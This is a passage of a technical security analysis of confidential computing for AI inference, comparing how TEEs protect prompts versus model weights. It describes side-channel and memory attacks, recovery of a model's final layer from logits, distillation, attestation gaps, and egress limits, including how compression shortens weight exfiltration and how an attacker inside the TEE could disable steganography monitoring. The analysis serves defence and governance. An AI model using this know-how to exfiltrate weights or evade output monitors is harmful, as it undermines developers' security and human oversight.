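OTRO does not hide the length of a prompt. Lee and colleagues measured how much the length reveals, assuming an attacker knows the prompt is one of 20,000 real ones. Identifying the prompt requires 14.29 bits of information (log₂ 20,000). Its length in bytes provides 8.75 bits, which leaves about 46 candidates on average (2^5.54). Also knowing the number of lookups would reduce this to about three, but OTRO adds dummy lookups that hide almost all of the extra information.

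For prompts longer than 500 bytes, length alone narrows the list of candidates to about two. A real attacker does not have a list that contains the exact prompt, so this test exaggerates the danger for original text. It is more realistic for standard forms or repeated questions.

### Software attacks that could reach the weight key

Hornetz and colleagues also used their method to recover an AES encryption key from a confidential virtual machine running an older style of AES code that looks up values in tables. If a loader decrypted weights with such code, a malicious host could obtain the key to the weights. Developers can avoid this by using the AES instructions built into modern processors, which don't need these tables.

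Other attacks on TDX could help someone watching cryptographic code. One is single-stepping, which means interrupting a TEE after every instruction to follow its work closely. Intel changed TDX to stop the known versions of this attack, but *TDXploit* describes a way around the change that is more than 99.99 percent accurate. In its review of TDX 1.5, Google notes that earlier reviews found several flaws in the firmware. A serious firmware flaw could expose both prompts and weights, although Intel can fix firmware with an update.

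An administrator may not need to exploit a flaw. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kubernetes has a standard command that opens a session inside a running workload. If a confidential virtual machine permits this, the cluster's administrator can enter it with full privileges and read the data inside, which could include prompts, the weight key and decrypted weights.

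EnclaveX, a system by Schambach and colleagues, releases keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and prevents anyone in the virtual machine from copying the application's memory. In their tests, its speed did not differ measurably from that of an ordinary confidential virtual machine. They assume that the attacker may also probe the server's memory. But EnclaveX relies on processor attestation, which TEE.fail can forge, so it probably does not protect against an attacker who has the equipment for TEE.fail.

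### Recovering weights from a model's outputs

A model's normal outputs carry some information about its weights out of the TEE. Before choosing a token, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used these scores to recover the final layer of several commercial models.

In its final layer, a model multiplies a list of *d* internal values *h* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce the logits *z* = *Wh*. The width *d* is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. If an attacker collects the logits for more than *d* prompts and places them side by side, they form the matrix *Z* = *WH*, where each column of *H* contains the internal values for one prompt. The attacker learns *d* from the rank of *Z*, which is the number of independent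 directions in the data. The attacker can then use standard linear algebra to recover the final layer up to a change of coordinates, as *WG*, where *G* is an unknown invertible *d* × *d* matrix.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI's interface let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see some of the resulting probabilities, so the attack worked without full lists of logits. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

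Around the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently used a similar method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of about 4,096. No published attack appears to have recovered all the weights of a large commercial model from its outputs. In a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a width of 16,000, the final layer would have 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3 percent of the total.

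Confidential computing does not stop this attack, because the approved program returns what it was designed to return. The attacker needs only a customer account, and the main defence is to limit what the interface reveals.

### A draft limit on the release of model information

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes such limits for logits, weights, internal values and other detailed model information. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires in March 2027 unless Das updates it. It describes an architecture but does not define a protocol or any hardware.

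Das proposes that the system check each release of sensitive information during a session, as well as the machine's state at the start. The information would stay inside the protected area until the system had confirmed who was requesting it, where it was going and how much that requester had already received. A protected counter would track that amount, so an attacker could not reset it by restoring an older copy of the virtual machine. The checks would have to cover every route out of the protected area, including debugging tools and links between GPUs.

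A cumulative limit could work well against the attack by Carlini and colleagues, which needs more than *d* independent sets of logits to recover the whole final layer. An attacker with many accounts could still combine their allowances unless the developer linked the accounts.

Das acknowledges that the proposal would not prevent someone from training another model on ordinary replies, a process called distillation. The resulting model imitates the original but has different weights. Distillation requires a model to start from, a large collection of replies and enough computing power to train on them. The imitation may perform well on the kinds of task those replies cover and poorly on others. Someone who copies the weights gets the original model with all its abilities, and can run or modify it without the developer's safeguards. A TEE can help prevent copying of the weights, but it has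 no effect on distillation through a normal customer account.

### The attacks compared

The entries for weights assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture.

| Attack | Access needed | Prompts exposed | Weights exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to an Intel server with DDR4 memory; under $1,000 | If users' traffic reaches a false SGX machine | If a key server accepts forged SGX evidence and the attacker has the encrypted weights |
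| Battering RAM | Physical access to an Intel or AMD server with DDR4 memory; under 50 euros | Yes, while in protected processor memory | Possibly, through the weight key or during loading |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system; under $1,000 | If users' traffic reaches a false machine, or the attacker extracts the TEE's private key | If a key server accepts forged evidence and the attacker has the encrypted weights |
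| Size and timing of replies | A view of the network | Often the topic, sometimes the text | No |
| TDXRay | Control of the host's software | Yes, most of the text | Only if vulnerable code reveals the weight key |
| Administrator session | Administrative rights over the cluster | Yes, if the virtual machine permits sessions | Yes, on the same condition |
| Recovery from logits | A customer account with detailed outputs | No | The final layer, up to a change of coordinates, and the model's width |
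| Distillation | A customer account and many replies | No | No; the attacker trains an imitation |

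## Which guarantees for prompts also hold for weights

A company that runs a service like Private Cloud Compute already has servers whose memory outsiders cannot read and which prove what software they are running before they receive a prompt. The company could decrypt its model's weights only on those servers and keep them encrypted everywhere else. To steal the weights, a thief would then have to defeat the same protections that keep prompts private, so one system would seem to secure both.

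Google DeepMind supports much of this argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which says that private inference protects both the prompt and the model while the model runs. The company considers inference an easier place to start than training, because moving training into TEEs would require bigger infrastructure changes and make models harder to debug.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that prompts and weights need separate designs because they take different routes through a system. Prompts and weights also need protection from different parties. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), confidential inference has to protect weights from cloud operators and users' inputs from the model's provider, which owns the weights.

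### When one system protects both

The argument for shared protection holds only if the weights are always encrypted outside the TEE and no insider controls the keys or the code.

Whether a deployment meets these conditions depends on the adversary. Suppose a developer trains a model on its own servers and rents cloud servers for inference. Unencrypted checkpoints may remain on the training servers, but the cloud provider can't access them. If the developer also runs its own key server and approves the code, the provider has to break the TEE to get either prompts or weights. So does a customer who runs the model on its own hardware. The argument is therefore largely right for both of these adversaries.

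Confidential computing does not protect weights from insiders who can copy a training checkpoint or change the key server's rules, or from a hacker who finds an unprotected copy on the developer's network. None of them has to attack a TEE, so a stronger TEE would not stop them.

An attacker can also get prompts without defeating the protections on the weights. Anthropic planned to decrypt prompts on an API server that never holds the weights, and an attack on the tokenizer under Intel TDX recovered only prompts. The protections that prompts and weights share are mainly the inference server's isolation and attestation.

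The table applies six common guarantees for prompts to weights.

| Guarantee | Does it hold for weights? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Yes, while the model runs | The same hardware protects both |
| No administrator access at run time | On the inference servers only | Other staff handle the weights and their key |
| Statelessness | No | The developer has to keep the weights |
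| Non-targetability | No | Every server with a full copy holds the same secret |
| Public software | Partly | The developer can publish the code but not the weights |
| Attestation to an outsider | For integrity, but not for secrecy | A report covers one machine and no other copies |

### Memory isolation and administrator access

Memory isolation carries over best from prompts to weights, because the processor and the GPU protect everything in the TEE's memory, regardless of what the data is. An attack that defeats the isolation can expose both prompts and weights, but their size and lifetime affect what the attacker gets.

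A hypothetical attack that reads 1 kilobyte of protected memory per second would need 40 seconds to read a 40-kilobyte prompt, by which time the server might have answered the request and deleted the prompt. The weights stay in memory for as long as the server runs, but a model of about a terabyte would take 33 years to read. A 32-byte key for the weights would take a fraction of a second, so a program that erases the key as soon as it has decrypted the weights would remove the easiest target.

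The ban on administrator access also helps protect weights on an inference server, because an administrator cannot copy the model from memory without opening a session. Apple excludes remote logins and any mechanism that could widen privileged access while a server is running, such as loading extra software.

For weights, these restrictions have to start earlier. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, specifies that a server must not load weights or accept user data until the relevant parties have verified its attestation. Otherwise, secrets are on a machine that nobody has checked. Looser startup rules like Google's can be enough for prompts, which arrive later, but may expose weights.

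An administrator might also get the weights through the storage, the key server or the training cluster, not just the inference server. A service can choose not to make extra copies of a prompt, for example in a cache, but a developer cannot avoid having the weights on training servers.

### Statelessness

Apple requires that its servers keep no trace of a prompt after the reply. This requirement cannot apply to weights because the servers need them to answer the next request.

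A server can lose its copy of the weights when it restarts, but it then fetches them again. The developer keeps an encrypted master copy and its key for as long as it uses the model.

Deletion protects prompts far more than weights. If a server properly deletes the prompts it has handled, an attacker who controls it for an hour can read only the prompts it handles in that hour. The same attacker can also take the weights, even if they have been in use for months or years, because they are kept for as long as the model is in service.

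Deleting prompts and hiding who sent them may even make weights harder to protect. Google DeepMind notes that an attacker can recover approximate weights or details of the architecture through a model's ordinary interface. It says that if such attacks prove practical, developers will need ways to detect them and limit access. The obvious way to detect them is to examine each customer's requests over time, which a service can't do without those records.

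Limiting how many requests each customer can send is easier. Apple's token system can restrict a device's requests without identifying its owner. Dittmar and colleagues write that Apple includes the token-granting token in each encrypted request so that it can act on abuse in future, although Apple says it does not yet use the token this way. Programs inside the TEE could also look for suspicious requests, but to recognize an attack spread over thousands of requests, they would have to keep some information between requests, which would weaken the promise of statelessness.

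### Non-targetability across 1,000 servers

Non-targetability protects prompts by making most compromised servers useless for reading a chosen person's prompts. Apple contrasts this with an ordinary cloud service, where every application server has credentials for the whole database, so compromising any one server exposes every user's data. Weights in a fleet of identical inference servers are exposed in much the same way, because each server can obtain the key to the whole model.

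Take a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 servers, one of which an attacker has compromised. The service sends each request to a random server, and only that server can decrypt it. For a user who sends 20 requests, the chance that at least one reaches the compromised server is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)²⁰ ≈ 2%.

An attacker who compromises one server would usually get only one of the 20 prompts, and might not know who wrote it. But if each server holds a full copy of the model, the attacker would also get all the weights.

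If the model is split over eight servers, compromising one exposes only an eighth of the weights, which would not run on its own. With the fleet divided into 125 groups of eight, an attacker who could choose which servers to compromise would need eight holding different pieces. An attacker who compromised servers at random would need about 22 on average (8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8)). To have a 50% chance of seeing at least one of the user's 20 prompts, an attacker would need 34 servers, and for a 50% chance of seeing all 20, 966.

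Splitting the weights into eight pieces protects them only if each piece has its own key. If all eight share one key, an attacker who extracts it from a single server can decrypt the other seven pieces from storage. Even with separate keys, the servers would probably run the same software and report the same measurement. A compromised server could then request all eight keys in turn, unless the key server assigned each machine to one piece and refused it the other keys.

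A larger fleet also increases the risk to the weights, but not to a user's prompts. Suppose each server has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being compromised and holds a full copy of the model. A user who sends 20 prompts has about a 0.2 percent chance of having at least one exposed, whatever the size of the fleet. The chance of the weights being exposed is about 10 percent with 1,000 servers and 63 percent with 10,000, because a single compromised server is enough.

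In practice, server compromises are often not independent. A flaw in shared software could expose every server at once, and then neither random routing nor splitting the model would help much.

Some of Apple's defences against targeted attacks also help protect weights. Apple inspects and seals its servers, and it makes large-scale hardware tampering expensive and likely to be noticed, which reduces the chance that any server is compromised. Random routing limits the damage after a compromise, but only for prompts.

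### Public software

Users need published code because they did not write the programs that read their prompts. A developer can inspect its own loader privately, so it does not have to publish the code to protect its weights from a cloud provider or a customer.

Publication can still help, because outside researchers may find a flaw the developer missed, and reproducible builds make it harder for an insider to add something in secret. For weights, though, finding such a program in a public log after it has run may be too late, because the evidence does not recover a stolen model.

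The weights have to stay private, and it is unclear how much this limits an outside review. Gloria Z offers two possibilities. Reviewers may be able to judge the software without seeing the model or the prompt, if both are simply numbers that the software multiplies. Or, because real inference software is complicated, an incomplete view of it may not be enough to establish that it works correctly. The first is more plausible for a small loader than for a full serving system with code written for one model's architecture.

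### Attestation and other copies of the weights

Attestation works well for weights when a key server verifies it before releasing a key. An outsider can also use it to learn which weights a machine has loaded. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this could work with proprietary weights and an open-source inference server.

The hardware measures the server software in a confidential virtual machine. That software computes *d* = H(*W*), a hash of the weights *W*, and adds *d* to the signed evidence. An outsider can trust *d* because the code that computed it is public. A separate audit program, running in a TEE with a GPU, can test the same weights on a benchmark and certify the score for *d*. One suggested benchmark measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. A user could then confirm that a server runs the weights that received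 the score, without seeing them.

The hash has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Gloria Z warns that a poorly specified scheme could give two significantly different models the same hash, even if the hash function is sound. This could happen if the software computed the hash before converting the weights to a less precise format.

A correct hash does not prove that *W* is secret, because every exact copy of *W* has the same hash. If a thief had a copy, the official server would still produce the same valid evidence.

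Gloria Z identifies a similar limit in discussing how to verify international agreements on AI. An attestation report describes only one deployment. The hypervisor on the same machine could start a second confidential virtual machine that uses a different model or skips all monitoring, and isolation would prevent either one from seeing the other. An auditor therefore needs evidence that a company's declarations are complete as well as accurate.

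The essay suggests some ways to approach completeness for computing power, such as tracking chips and comparing declared work with power use and network traffic. These methods would not find a stolen model on a disk, because storing it needs no GPU and almost no power. Gloria Z observes that models, unlike nuclear material, can be "trivially duplicated".

In another proposed check, a GPU is given a calculation that it can finish in time only if the weights are already in its memory. A correct answer on time is evidence that the GPU holds the weights, but it does not rule out copies elsewhere. Apple's ledger of Google Cloud hardware has the same limitation. It can help expose an unlisted server if someone tries to add it to the fleet, but a person who steals weights has no reason to do that.

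Copies of a prompt are easier to account for than copies of a model's weights because the user's device creates the first copy of the prompt and decides where to send it. If the device sends the prompt only to attested servers whose software doesn't retain it, another copy can appear only if one of those protections fails or the device leaks it. To make a similar case for weights, a developer would have to use attested servers from the start of training. If it trains the model on ordinary servers and encrypts the weights afterwards, attestation can cover only what happens after that, so it can't rule out an earlier theft.

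### Egress limits

The size of weights gives them one advantage that prompts lack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the principle behind egress limits: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however they broke in.

Limits on outgoing data, called egress limits, can protect model weights but not prompts, because prompts are much smaller. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion one-byte weights and its servers share an egress limit of 1 megabit per second. Sending out the weights, which total 8.4 trillion bits, would take 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days. Sending out a 40-kilobyte prompt, which is 320,000 bits, would take about a third of a second. A limit strict enough to hold back the prompt would also make ordinary replies unusably slow.

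The figure of 97 days is an upper estimate for this model because a thief can compress the weights first, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). If compression made the weights ten times smaller, exfiltrating them could take less than ten days.

The limit also has to apply to the servers as a group. If each of 1,000 servers had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controlled them all could send a different part of the model from each and finish in about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The hardware cap that Thiergart and colleagues propose therefore covers all traffic leaving a Weight Enclave, and it would hold even if nobody detected the theft. But at 1 megabit per second, an undetected thief could still take nearly four copies of the model in a year, so the draft also calls for monitoring and a record of how much data has left.

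A busy service may need a much higher limit. If 1,000 servers each produced 2,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, their replies would total 64 megabits per second. An attacker who used all of that capacity could copy out the whole model in about a day and a half.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce legitimate traffic. Systems that need large amounts of data can go inside the Weight Enclave. Software there can combine results or remove the model's reasoning before sending an answer out. For research, the protected model could write a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave could carry it out.

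Compression also helps, because text generally compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a more radical arrangement in which a weaker model writes the full reply and the most capable model only answers the weaker model's questions, using a limited number of bits. Both methods let a developer set a stricter limit. Neither helps much against the theft of prompts, because prompts are also text and would compress just as well.

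Protecting prompts can also make egress limits less effective. Thiergart and colleagues want to monitor outgoing traffic for steganography, which is data hidden in innocent-looking output. If replies leave the TEE encrypted for the user's device, a monitor outside can count the bytes but cannot read them. Any inspection of the text has to happen inside the TEE, where an attacker who has taken over the program could switch the inspection off. Padding replies to hide their length also uses bandwidth. If it doubled the traffic, the developer would have to double the limit, and the 97 days would fall to about 49.
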